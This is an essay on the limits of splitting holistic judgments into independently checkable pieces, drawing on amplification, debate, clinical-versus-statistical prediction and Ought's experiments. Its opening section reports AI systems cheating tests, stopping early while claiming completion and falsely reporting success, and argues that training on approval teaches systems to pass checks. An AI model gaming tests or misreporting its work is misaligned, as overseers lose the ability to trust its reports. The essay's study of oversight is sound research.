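# Limits of splitting holistic judgments into independently checkable pieces

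## What splitting a judgment into checkable pieces requires

A holistic judgment is a verdict reached by weighing many considerations together, with no agreed rule for combining them. Decisions about which research to fund are usually holistic. For example, a funder may have money for only one of two research programmes, A and B. An AI system reads both proposals and the related literature, which is far more than the funder could read, and recommends A. The funder can approve or reject the recommendation but cannot assess it as a whole, so the approval may be only weak evidence that A is the better choice. One proposed remedy is to replace the large verdict with smaller ones that people can check separately.

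### Why approval is a weak signal

Developers train AI systems on human approval by having people rate outputs, then adjusting the system to produce more of what was rated highly. The ratings are the training signal, and they are only as good as the raters' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where such a signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge how well a car drives. The paper classes designing a public transit system as "beyond human scale", because no single person can take in enough to judge it. A city could wait to see how each system performs, but each data point would take ten years to arrive. The funder is slightly worse off, because the losing programme never produces results to compare with the winner's.

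Andreas Stuhlmüller, president of the research organisation Ought, described the difficulty in a 2019 talk on delegating open-ended work. He considered experts, human or machine, who care only about the score a client gives their answer. The client cannot score the outcome, which may be many years away and still open to interpretation when it arrives. Scoring the reasoning is no easier, because the client went to the experts for knowledge the client lacks. Stuhlmüller's human example is a funder who wants the best way to treat cancer and pays researchers who also want to look impressive.

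If the funder approves A anyway and the developers train on that approval, the system learns to produce recommendations that this funder approves of, an unknown share of which are good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In their argument, selection for approval is enough to cause this, even if the system has no hidden intent.

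A crude form of the problem was already visible in the first half of 2026. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and stop early but report that they have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Failures like these are easy to spot because everyone knows in advance that an impossible task has not been solved, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about A and B.

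The funder could also fall back on something measurable, such as citations in the first two years. Christiano and colleagues are wary of this too, because a proxy that tracks the real goal reasonably well can stop tracking it once a system optimises the proxy hard. Their example is a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction by manipulating the users.

### Pieces, checks and the way back to the whole

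Hard questions are often related to easier ones. Stuhlmüller gives the example of a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. A layperson cannot tell whether it is better to answer that the risks outweigh the benefits or that the operation pays for itself within ten years. But they can read one clinical trial and choose the better of two summaries of the factors it mentions. The hope is to work up from easier questions like this to harder ones like whether to have the surgery, relying at each step on answers that somebody has been able to check.

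A split, or decomposition, is a set of smaller questions whose answers should settle a larger one, and each smaller question or claim is a piece. A piece is self-contained if someone who sees nothing else of the task can judge it correctly. An independent check is a verdict on one piece by a person who does not see the other pieces or the verdicts on them. An organiser can always isolate the checkers from one another, but they will still misjudge pieces that are not self-contained. Isolation does not make their errors statistically independent either, because two checkers who never meet may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

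The combination rule turns verdicts on the pieces into a verdict on the whole. It can be arithmetic, or a person can read all the verdicts and decide. The person's decision is still a holistic judgment, though over a smaller and cleaner set of inputs. Completeness means the split leaves out nothing that could change the overall verdict. Checking the pieces, however carefully, does not show whether something was left out.

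Pieces can also be crisp or fuzzy, a distinction Bowkis and colleagues take from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent people may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks need not be difficult. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down how. The troublesome ones are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly agreed must carry light waves.

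The choice between A and B might split as follows.

| Piece | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do the studies cited for A and B report the figures that the recommendation quotes? | Crisp | A checker can open the studies and compare |
| Do both budgets add up and fit within the grant? | Crisp | Arithmetic |
| How likely is each programme to reach its stated goal within five years? | Fuzzy | A forecast on which specialists differ |
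| How much would each programme add to what other groups are doing? | Fuzzy | Depends on a view of the whole field |
| How much would success in each serve the funder's aims? | Fuzzy | A value judgment |

The clear-cut pieces are worth checking, since an invented figure should disqualify a recommendation. But if two competent funders disagreed about A and B, their disagreement would almost certainly be over the other three pieces.

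Christiano and colleagues split a similar choice, between two designs for a transit system, in much the same way. They first ask about usefulness, cost and possible problems. They then divide cost into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and divide construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The questions get smaller at each level, but not all of them get more precise. Those near the bottom include the social consequences of the system and the city's "intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much it values a benefit now over the same benefit later. Combining the answers requires further value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable.

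### Splitting the work and splitting the check

An organiser can split the work of producing an answer, or only the work of checking one. With A and B, the organiser might split production by having five analysts each study one aspect and a sixth write the recommendation from their reports. To split only the checking, the organiser takes an existing recommendation, however it was produced, and divides up its assessment.

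Stuhlmüller calls this second arrangement factored evaluation, and he demonstrated it with Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. A participant who has not read the Wikipedia article on the project must choose between two answers about whether it could have worked. One answer is that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The participant asks for an argument and then asks how strong it is. This leads to a television programme whose makers built a boat from the material, and then to whether they thought the idea would work at scale. Two quotations from the article are enough to show that they built a small boat and doubted that anyone could build a carrier. The participant never needs to understand the project as a whole.

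Checking an answer in pieces doesn't restrict how the answer is produced. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving an interesting problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Their method splits problems only to generate training data, and the trained system may end up with heuristics that treat the problem holistically. Splitting is therefore compatible with a system that reaches its answer by something like intuition, provided that people can check the answer in pieces afterwards.

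### Four arrangements built on splitting

Factored cognition is Ought's name for a research programme on doing complex thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment about a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person is given a hundred equally capable assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each assistant then gets a hundred assistants too. Three levels of delegation supply more than a million fifteen-minute stints of work, and Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach. The idea matters for machine learning because small, explicit steps leave a record that a system can learn from. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, with outcome-based ones,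 in which they supervise only the final result. Ought also tried the idea with human participants, with partial success.

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns the thought experiment into a training method. A person H works on a question with several copies of the current AI system X. H asks X a smaller question, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these answers the original question. The developers train X to predict this team's answers directly, which makes both X and the next team a little better, and the cycle repeats. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work; if all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The method uses no external measure of a good answer, since the standard is implicit in how H combines X's answers. In tests on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the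 distance between two points in a network of 64, X learned almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting in H's place, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

HCH is an idealised version of amplification that leaves out the imperfections of machine learning. The name is deliberately circular and stands for "humans consulting HCH". A human answers a question with the help of a machine that answers every question exactly as that human would if given the same machine. This forms a tree of people. The person at the top has, say, an hour to answer the question about A and B. Everyone who receives a question from above also has an hour and may pass questions down. Nobody could build such a tree, but it isolates what a person with limited time can do when they can get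 good answers to any question they think to ask.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks a winner. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater names Alaska and the other Bali; the first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The complete case for either place is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large for the judge to examine. The debaters follow a single path down it, and if both are strong, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any question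 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. A judge who evaluates answers directly can settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. NP is believed to be smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since their theorem concerns judges that never make a mistake.

### A split that exists and a split that someone can find

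These arrangements rest on the factored cognition hypothesis, informally the idea that any task can be split into pieces small enough for a person to handle. In its weaker form, every question has a tree of claims supporting its correct answer, and the judge can verify every leaf (a claim at the end of a branch). In its stronger form, the people in HCH actually reach the correct answer, so they must find a workable tree without knowing the answer in advance.

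At each branching, the tree must include the easily overlooked claim that the pieces together imply the claim above them. An opponent can dispute this claim like any other piece. For the funder, it is the claim that the five verdicts together favour A, and it is probably the fuzziest piece.

Even in school mathematics, a split into checkable pieces can exist without being easy to find. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, it is enough to show that any finite list of primes leaves one out. If you multiply the primes on the list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so some other prime must. Each step is easy to verify, but someone who has never seen the proof might not think to ask about finite lists. Suppose a question has *n* possible splits, only one of them has pieces easy enough to verify, and a person can try 100 at random. The chance of finding that split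 is 100/*n*, or 1% when *n* is 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, even though the split always exists.

Debate needs only the weaker form, because the debaters do the searching, using the abilities they gained in training. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage, because debate can work even where thinking of good subquestions is superhumanly difficult, whereas in ordinary amplification a person, or a model imitating a person, has to think of them. They add that the advantage disappears if developers also train the questioner in amplification to expose inconsistencies in the answers. In practice, the existence of a good tree for the true answer is not quite enough for debate either. Someone must also find the flaw in the case for a false answer, and this search fails when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is known to contain a flaw but neither side can feasibly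 locate it.

HCH might make up for poor splits by sheer size. A tree in which every person consults two others, carried down 99 levels, contains about 10^30 people, which leaves room for a great many fruitless attempts. If amplification doubled the effective size of the tree with each round, and training lost nothing along the way, about a hundred rounds would approximate it. A sceptic could reply that people usually arrive at good questions by answering worse ones first, and a person with an hour can do this only a few times. Asking a helper what to ask passes the difficulty to someone with less context. This objection seems hard to dismiss for choices like the funder's. Some weeks into the comparison, a programme officer might notice that A's whole advantage depends on an instrument that nobody has built yet. Only then would a question about the instrument, which is not among the five pieces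 in the table, seem worth asking.

### The argument in five premises

The case for replacing approval of a whole recommendation with checks on its pieces has five premises:

1. Someone can find a suitable split.
2. Its pieces are self-contained.
3. People judge the pieces more reliably than they judge the whole.
4. The verdicts on the pieces, properly combined, settle the whole.
5. All of this survives when a system has optimised its answer to pass the checks.

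The first four requirements plainly hold for some questions. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many primes there are up to a very large number. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half the same way, and repeat until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The split is obvious, the last piece can be checked without knowing the rest, testing one number is far easier than counting all the primes, and the counts are combined by adding them.

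The choice between A and B has none of these conveniences to the same degree. For the first premise, Christiano and colleagues deliberately require only that a split help at all, even if it is inefficient, since a team that does 10% better than a single copy of X still gives X something to learn from. They note that human organisations often outperform individuals. This is fair evidence that divided work can succeed, but rather weak evidence for the second premise, because colleagues in an organisation talk to one another. For material too long for one person, such as a hundred-page design document, Christiano and colleagues only hope that questions can be broken down until each depends on isolated facts. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about a judge who can follow any three consecutive statements of a debate but not all hundred. The theory allows for such a judge, but real people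 in that position may make more mistakes.

Fuzzy pieces mainly undermine the third premise. Bowkis and colleagues hold that a split is still useful if some of its pieces call for judgment, as long as each is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They regard it as an open question how far this is true of the research tasks they consider. A split can also produce a narrower question that is about as hard as the original. For example, "How likely is A to reach its goal?" may be nearly as hard to answer as "Should we fund A?"

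On the fourth, Irving and colleagues observe that a debate over one line of evidence works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but whether it works in general is unclear. Bowkis and colleagues give a case where it fails. Ten papers each support the conclusion that a new AI system is safe, and each is correct within its stated uncertainty, but all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave. Anyone who combines them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

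The fifth premise differs from the others because a split could satisfy the first four for an honest analyst's recommendation and still fail for a trained system's. Training against checks on pieces rewards whatever passes those checks, just as training against approval rewarded whatever the funder approved of. If checkers tend to overrate confident forecasts, the system will learn to make confident forecasts. Christiano and colleagues set a low bar for the first premise, which seems less adequate here because a split that helps on average may help least with the recommendations that training has selected.

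## One judge scoring by parts instead of by overall impression

The strongest evidence for splitting judgments comes from psychologists' studies of a single judge who reads a whole file. A doctor, loan officer or admissions committee member can either form an overall impression of a case or score its parts and let a rule combine the scores. Researchers have compared the two methods many times since the 1950s, and the combined scores have usually done at least as well as the overall impressions.

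### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, published the founding comparison in 1954. He contrasted what he called clinical prediction, in which a trained person studies the information and reaches a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that the studies Meehl reviewed favoured the formulas, and that 25 years of further research had not produced one study in which clinicians did better from the same codable inputs. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

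The usual formula is a linear model, which multiplies each item of information by a weight and adds up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes. Dawes showed that much cruder weights also beat the judges. His psychology department at the University of Oregon had three figures for each graduate student: an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. He put the three on a common scale and weighted them equally. The result correlated 0.48 with the ratings faculty later gave the students. The correlation was 0.38 for fitted weights tested on new cases and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings, although Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

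If scores and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, a judge whose ratings correlate 0.19 with the outcome picks the better of two random candidates about 56% of the time. At 0.48 this rises to about 66%, so a funder choosing between two programmes would still pick the worse one about a third of the time. A dean who saw similar figures for admissions objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes asked in reply why anyone thought the rest of the variation in outcomes was predictable.

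He also listed the correlations between predictions and true values in five studies, including the Oregon one. The "random" weights in the table have the right sign, but their sizes are random.

| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
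| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, under a formula the experimenters made up | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Using better judges does not seem to solve the problem. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the first study beat equal weights, and none beat the best-fitting formula. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for linear models of their judgments. A later reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed this result. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

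### Why a fixed rule does better

A "model of the judge" is a linear model that researchers fit to the judge's predictions instead of to the outcomes. It contains no knowledge that the judge lacks, yet it predicted better than the judge in all five studies. The usual explanation is that the judge's predictions contain noise, because a judge weighs the same facts a little differently from case to case, depending on context or irrelevant details, whereas the model applies the judge's average weights every time.

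Inconsistency can greatly reduce a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge's average policy would correlate 0.50 with the outcome if applied consistently, but random variation from case to case adds as much variance as the policy does. The judge's actual correlation is then 0.50/√2, or about 0.35. This is close to the result for the Illinois students, whose judgments correlated 0.33 with the outcome, compared with 0.50 for the models of them.

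However, the judges' policies deserve little of the credit, since random weights did about as well on average. Once the signs are right, the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different variable. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

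In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors therefore lost information when they combined the features into an overall rating, although fitting the regression required the survival times.

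Adding up separate considerations can work well even when they interact, as the ellipses in the table show. Each ellipse's value was size times eccentricity, plus eccentricity times grayness, plus size times grayness. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the judgments of people who saw the right answer after every trial. Adding works here because more of any feature raises the value whatever the other features are. Dawes calls this relationship conditionally monotone. His case for linear models depends on this condition, which many interactions satisfy.

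His example closest to a funder's problem is a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop people more effectively, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on the three resulting dimensions: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the dimensions equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure than either the standard one or the hollow-point, and the city adopted it. Neither the policymakers nor the ballistics experts had to make the other group's judgments. But the method suited this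 problem unusually well, because all but eight of the bullets were outclassed by another bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. A funder comparing just two research programmes, each better in some respect, may be unable to eliminate either, and the choice would then depend entirely on the weights.

### Delaying the overall verdict

Dawes would leave the final step to arithmetic. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, keep an overall human verdict but postpone it. Their mediating assessments protocol adapts the structured job interview to decisions such as whether to acquire a company. It runs as follows:

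1. The decision makers name in advance a handful of attributes critical to the decision, such as the quality of the other company's management. These are the mediating assessments.
2. The team investigating the deal writes a chapter on each attribute and ends it with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence supports or opposes the deal. The rating leaves aside how much the attribute matters.
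3. The board takes the chapters in turn. Members consider each rating individually and then as a group, and accept or amend it. They refrain from general comments about the deal.
4. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

The board can stop early if someone finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. It also considers make-or-break attributes first, since the cost of a new technology hardly matters if the technology will not work.

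The protocol delays the overall judgment because people form an impression quickly, revise it slowly and interpret later evidence to fit it. An investor who has just watched an impressive product demonstration is likely to rate the management more highly too. Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview republished by the NZ Herald, that one essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

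Kahneman's reason for keeping intuition comes from his service in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers' overall ratings poorly predicted how recruits would turn out, so he had the interviewers score six traits instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive evaluation from an unstructured interview. An intuitive prediction made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best. The interviewers evidently knew something that the six scores did not capture, but their intuition was more useful after they had scored the traits.

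Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition and partly because criteria may interact. The first reason concerns acceptance more than accuracy, and the ellipses make the second less compelling. There is also little direct evidence for the protocol. Much of the support comes from hiring, where employers can see how recruits perform. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol thought it had made better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues expect that measuring the effects will take years.

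### When splitting an estimate helps and when it hurts

Some pieces of a holistic judgment are quantities, so researchers can compare estimates of them with the true values. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities. Some people guessed directly, while others estimated components chosen by the researchers, which were multiplied to give the target. The researchers measured accuracy with the error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 10 for an answer ten times too high or too low.

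Splitting mostly helped with very large, unfamiliar numbers, sometimes greatly. Direct guesses at the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were off by a factor of 93 on average, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. For the world's wheat harvest, splitting cut the error ratio from 46 to 7. But it made estimates of some smaller numbers worse, raising the ratio from 5 to 47 for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, about 2,800, and from 10 to 20 for bank failures. The pattern had exceptions, since splitting helped with the circumference of a half-dollar coin and seemed to hurt slightly with the circulation of a popular magazine.

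MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for success. The target should be hard to estimate directly, each part should have a smaller relative error than the target, and the errors in the parts should not run strongly in the same direction. The immigration problem failed at least the second condition, because people's estimates of each part varied as widely as their direct estimates of the whole.

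The direction of the errors can matter as much as their size. Suppose programme A will need 10 researchers at $100,000 each, for a true cost of $1 million. An analyst who overestimates both figures by 20% gets $1.44 million, an error of 44%. If the analyst instead overestimates the number of researchers by 20% and underestimates the salary by 20%, the answer is $960,000, only 4% off. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor also warns that estimates built by multiplication are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

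Probabilities can be safer to split, if the split is an average and not a product. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how random error in the parts feeds into the final probability, and when the result is noisier or steadier than a direct estimate. Take the chance that A succeeds, and let everything hinge on whether a new instrument works:

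P(success) = P(success if it works) × P(it works) + P(success if it fails) × P(it fails)

If a judge thinks an instrument has a 0.5 chance of working, and that a mission has a 0.8 chance of success if it works and 0.2 if it fails, the overall probability of success is 0.5. Changing the 0.8 to 0.9 raises the overall probability by only 0.05, because the instrument has only a 0.5 chance of working. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, found that estimates built this way were more reliable and accurate than direct ones. Combining the conditional probabilities reduced random error and made the answers less extreme.

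Scoring by parts also seems to make value judgments more consistent, though the evidence doesn't show whether those judgments are correct. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) caution that inconsistency in the part scores can carry through to the total, and they derive conditions under which splitting still makes the total more consistent. In a later experiment, reported in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) found that scoring attributes and adding them up gave a measurable improvement over rating options whole. The number of attributes did not significantly affect the random error. A funder who scores this way might give much the same answer next month even if that answer is wrong.

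### Splitting forecasts with AI models

The forum review *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found only weak evidence that multiplying component probabilities makes yes-or-no forecasts more accurate. Part of the difficulty is finding components that are separate. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a language model to split a forecasting question into independent or "semi-independent" facts that together determine the answer. The prompt's example question is whether a company will go bankrupt, and its parts include the company's revenue and the state of the broader market, which are not fully separate because a recession would worsen both.

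Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then received the subforecasts along with the ordinary research and gave a final probability. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. The confidence intervals overlap, but the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data.

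The gain came entirely from calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched how often events happened. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not, and their score for this fell from 0.091 to 0.083. This fits the finding that splitting makes people's probabilities less extreme. It is less clear that splitting caused the gain, because the subquestions also brought extra research, most of it two days more recent, and Bosse and colleagues did not test the unsplit question with the same amount of extra research.

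### When nobody scoring the parts has seen the file

In most of these studies, the people who scored the parts could also see the rest of the case. The doctors could examine the whole biopsy, and the army interviewers met the recruits. In the test of subquestions, the final forecaster read all the subforecasts and the research behind them. If five people separately check five pieces of the recommendation to fund A, there may be no one who sees the whole case.

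Isolation keeps one rating from influencing the next, because a checker who never sees the other pieces cannot carry an impression over from them. The protocol's users can only try to avoid this. But with isolated checkers, the organiser loses the late intuitive verdict that improved Kahneman's predictions. Someone could still form an overall view from the five ratings, but without having talked to the recruit, as the army interviewers had. The organiser also loses the chance to stop for a decisive fact, since a checker who confirms the budget for A's instrument has no particular reason to mention that nobody has ever built such an instrument.

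Experts had also chosen the parts, usually after seeing many similar cases. Admissions officers know that good grades should raise an applicant's score. For a novel research programme, it may be unclear whether a feature should raise or lower the score. For example, a second group working on the same problem makes A more valuable if the result will need replication, and less valuable if one result is enough. This breaks the condition that let a weighted sum work for the ellipses. If value depends on the product of two independent features, each distributed symmetrically around zero, then no sum of the features with fixed weights correlates with value.

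The lack of known outcomes doesn't rule out scoring by parts, because equal weights don't require them. Dawes recommended equal weights for exactly this situation. His example was admitting students for their eventual "professional self-actualization", which nobody could measure for at least 20 years. Critics thought formulas might lose to intuition on such distant outcomes, and he fairly answered that they had no evidence. But in his own studies, outcomes also showed whether the chosen parts predicted anything. A funder without them could score every proposal consistently on the wrong things and never find out. Rubrics for AI answers and the criterion scores of grant reviewers carry the same risk wherever nobody checks them against results. An organisation that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision can at least review its old ratings, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest, but one making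 a one-off strategic choice has little to review.

A lone judge facing a novel question would also lack tested parts and known outcomes. Splitting the work among checkers removes only the view of the whole file. So a funder who could read both proposals and the related literature would have good reason to score A and B part by part before deciding. But the funder who needs an AI system's recommendation cannot read all of that material.

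## Experiments that shared a task among workers who saw only a piece

Ought came closer to the funder's position in two experiments that let each person see or do only a small part of a task. In the first, programmers working in relay had to find their own ways to divide each problem. In the second, an expert who had read a whole film review supplied the pieces, and other people only judged them. The more recent experiments with AI models also differ in whether the workers have to find a split or are given one.

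### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and code, and the chain continued until someone computed the right answer or the players gave up. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Ten minutes could therefore be too short to understand a problem and make progress on it, and Ought hoped players would set small jobs for their successors.

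The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, and a programmer working alone might have needed that long for one of the harder ones. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so some attempts may have failed because the chain of players stopped too early.

Results varied widely between problems. On Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs but did not finish it. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. One line of their program handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there when the last player stopped. By then the program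 was too large for anyone to understand and debug in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a specific job that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players could rarely turn debugging into a self-contained job, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

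Ought's main conclusion was that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these puzzles in relay than alone. It declined to conclude that relay work is much less efficient, because it had not run a rigorous comparison and most of the relay problems were never finished, which left few completion times to compare. The players were also new to the method and might have divided problems better with practice. The project's leader later added that he could not tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was responsible.

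The relay also provides little evidence about independent checks, because every player could read what earlier players had left. It mainly tested whether people in a hurry can find a good way to split a task, and they usually couldn't.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

For its second experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought had experts do the splitting. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One example is that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it. Each case came in three versions:

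- Depth 0 was the claim alone.
- Depth 1 added quotations for and against the claim.
- Depth 2 put subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Each step had about 200 characters of supporting quotations and about 200 of rebuttals, while a whole review might have 5,000. At least four people judged each step. Ought tried to keep them from seeing other steps of the same tree, and discarded the judgments of those who reported seeing any.

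Ought's rule for combining the judgments was that a claim failed if any step was weak. A step counted as weak if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates fell below a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought prioritized precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) over recall (the share of true claims that are accepted). After seeing the data, it chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%.

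| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees because they include two that Ought meant to leave out. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the judges at depth 0 did no better than chance. When Ought asked people to guess from the claim alone, they got 20 of the 51 right, so the quotations clearly helped.

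It is less clear that the splitting helped. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so it involves no splitting, and with about 50 trees, the gap between 65% and 69% is far too small to mean much. Ought says its results do not show whether depth 1 and depth 2 differ. Some of the depth-2 judges also had slightly more text to read.

Even these modest figures are flattering, because Ought tuned the settings on the same trees that it used to measure accuracy. At depth 2, other settings gave quite different results:

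| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The best settings used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. This worked because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims.

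Ought studied the mistakes in the middle setting and counted nine false claims accepted and twelve true claims rejected. (These counts imply 57% accuracy, slightly below the 59% in the table.) In eight of the nine accepted false claims, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight the individual steps were too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's statements about Chinese history, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations and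 no quotation showed that anything was missing.

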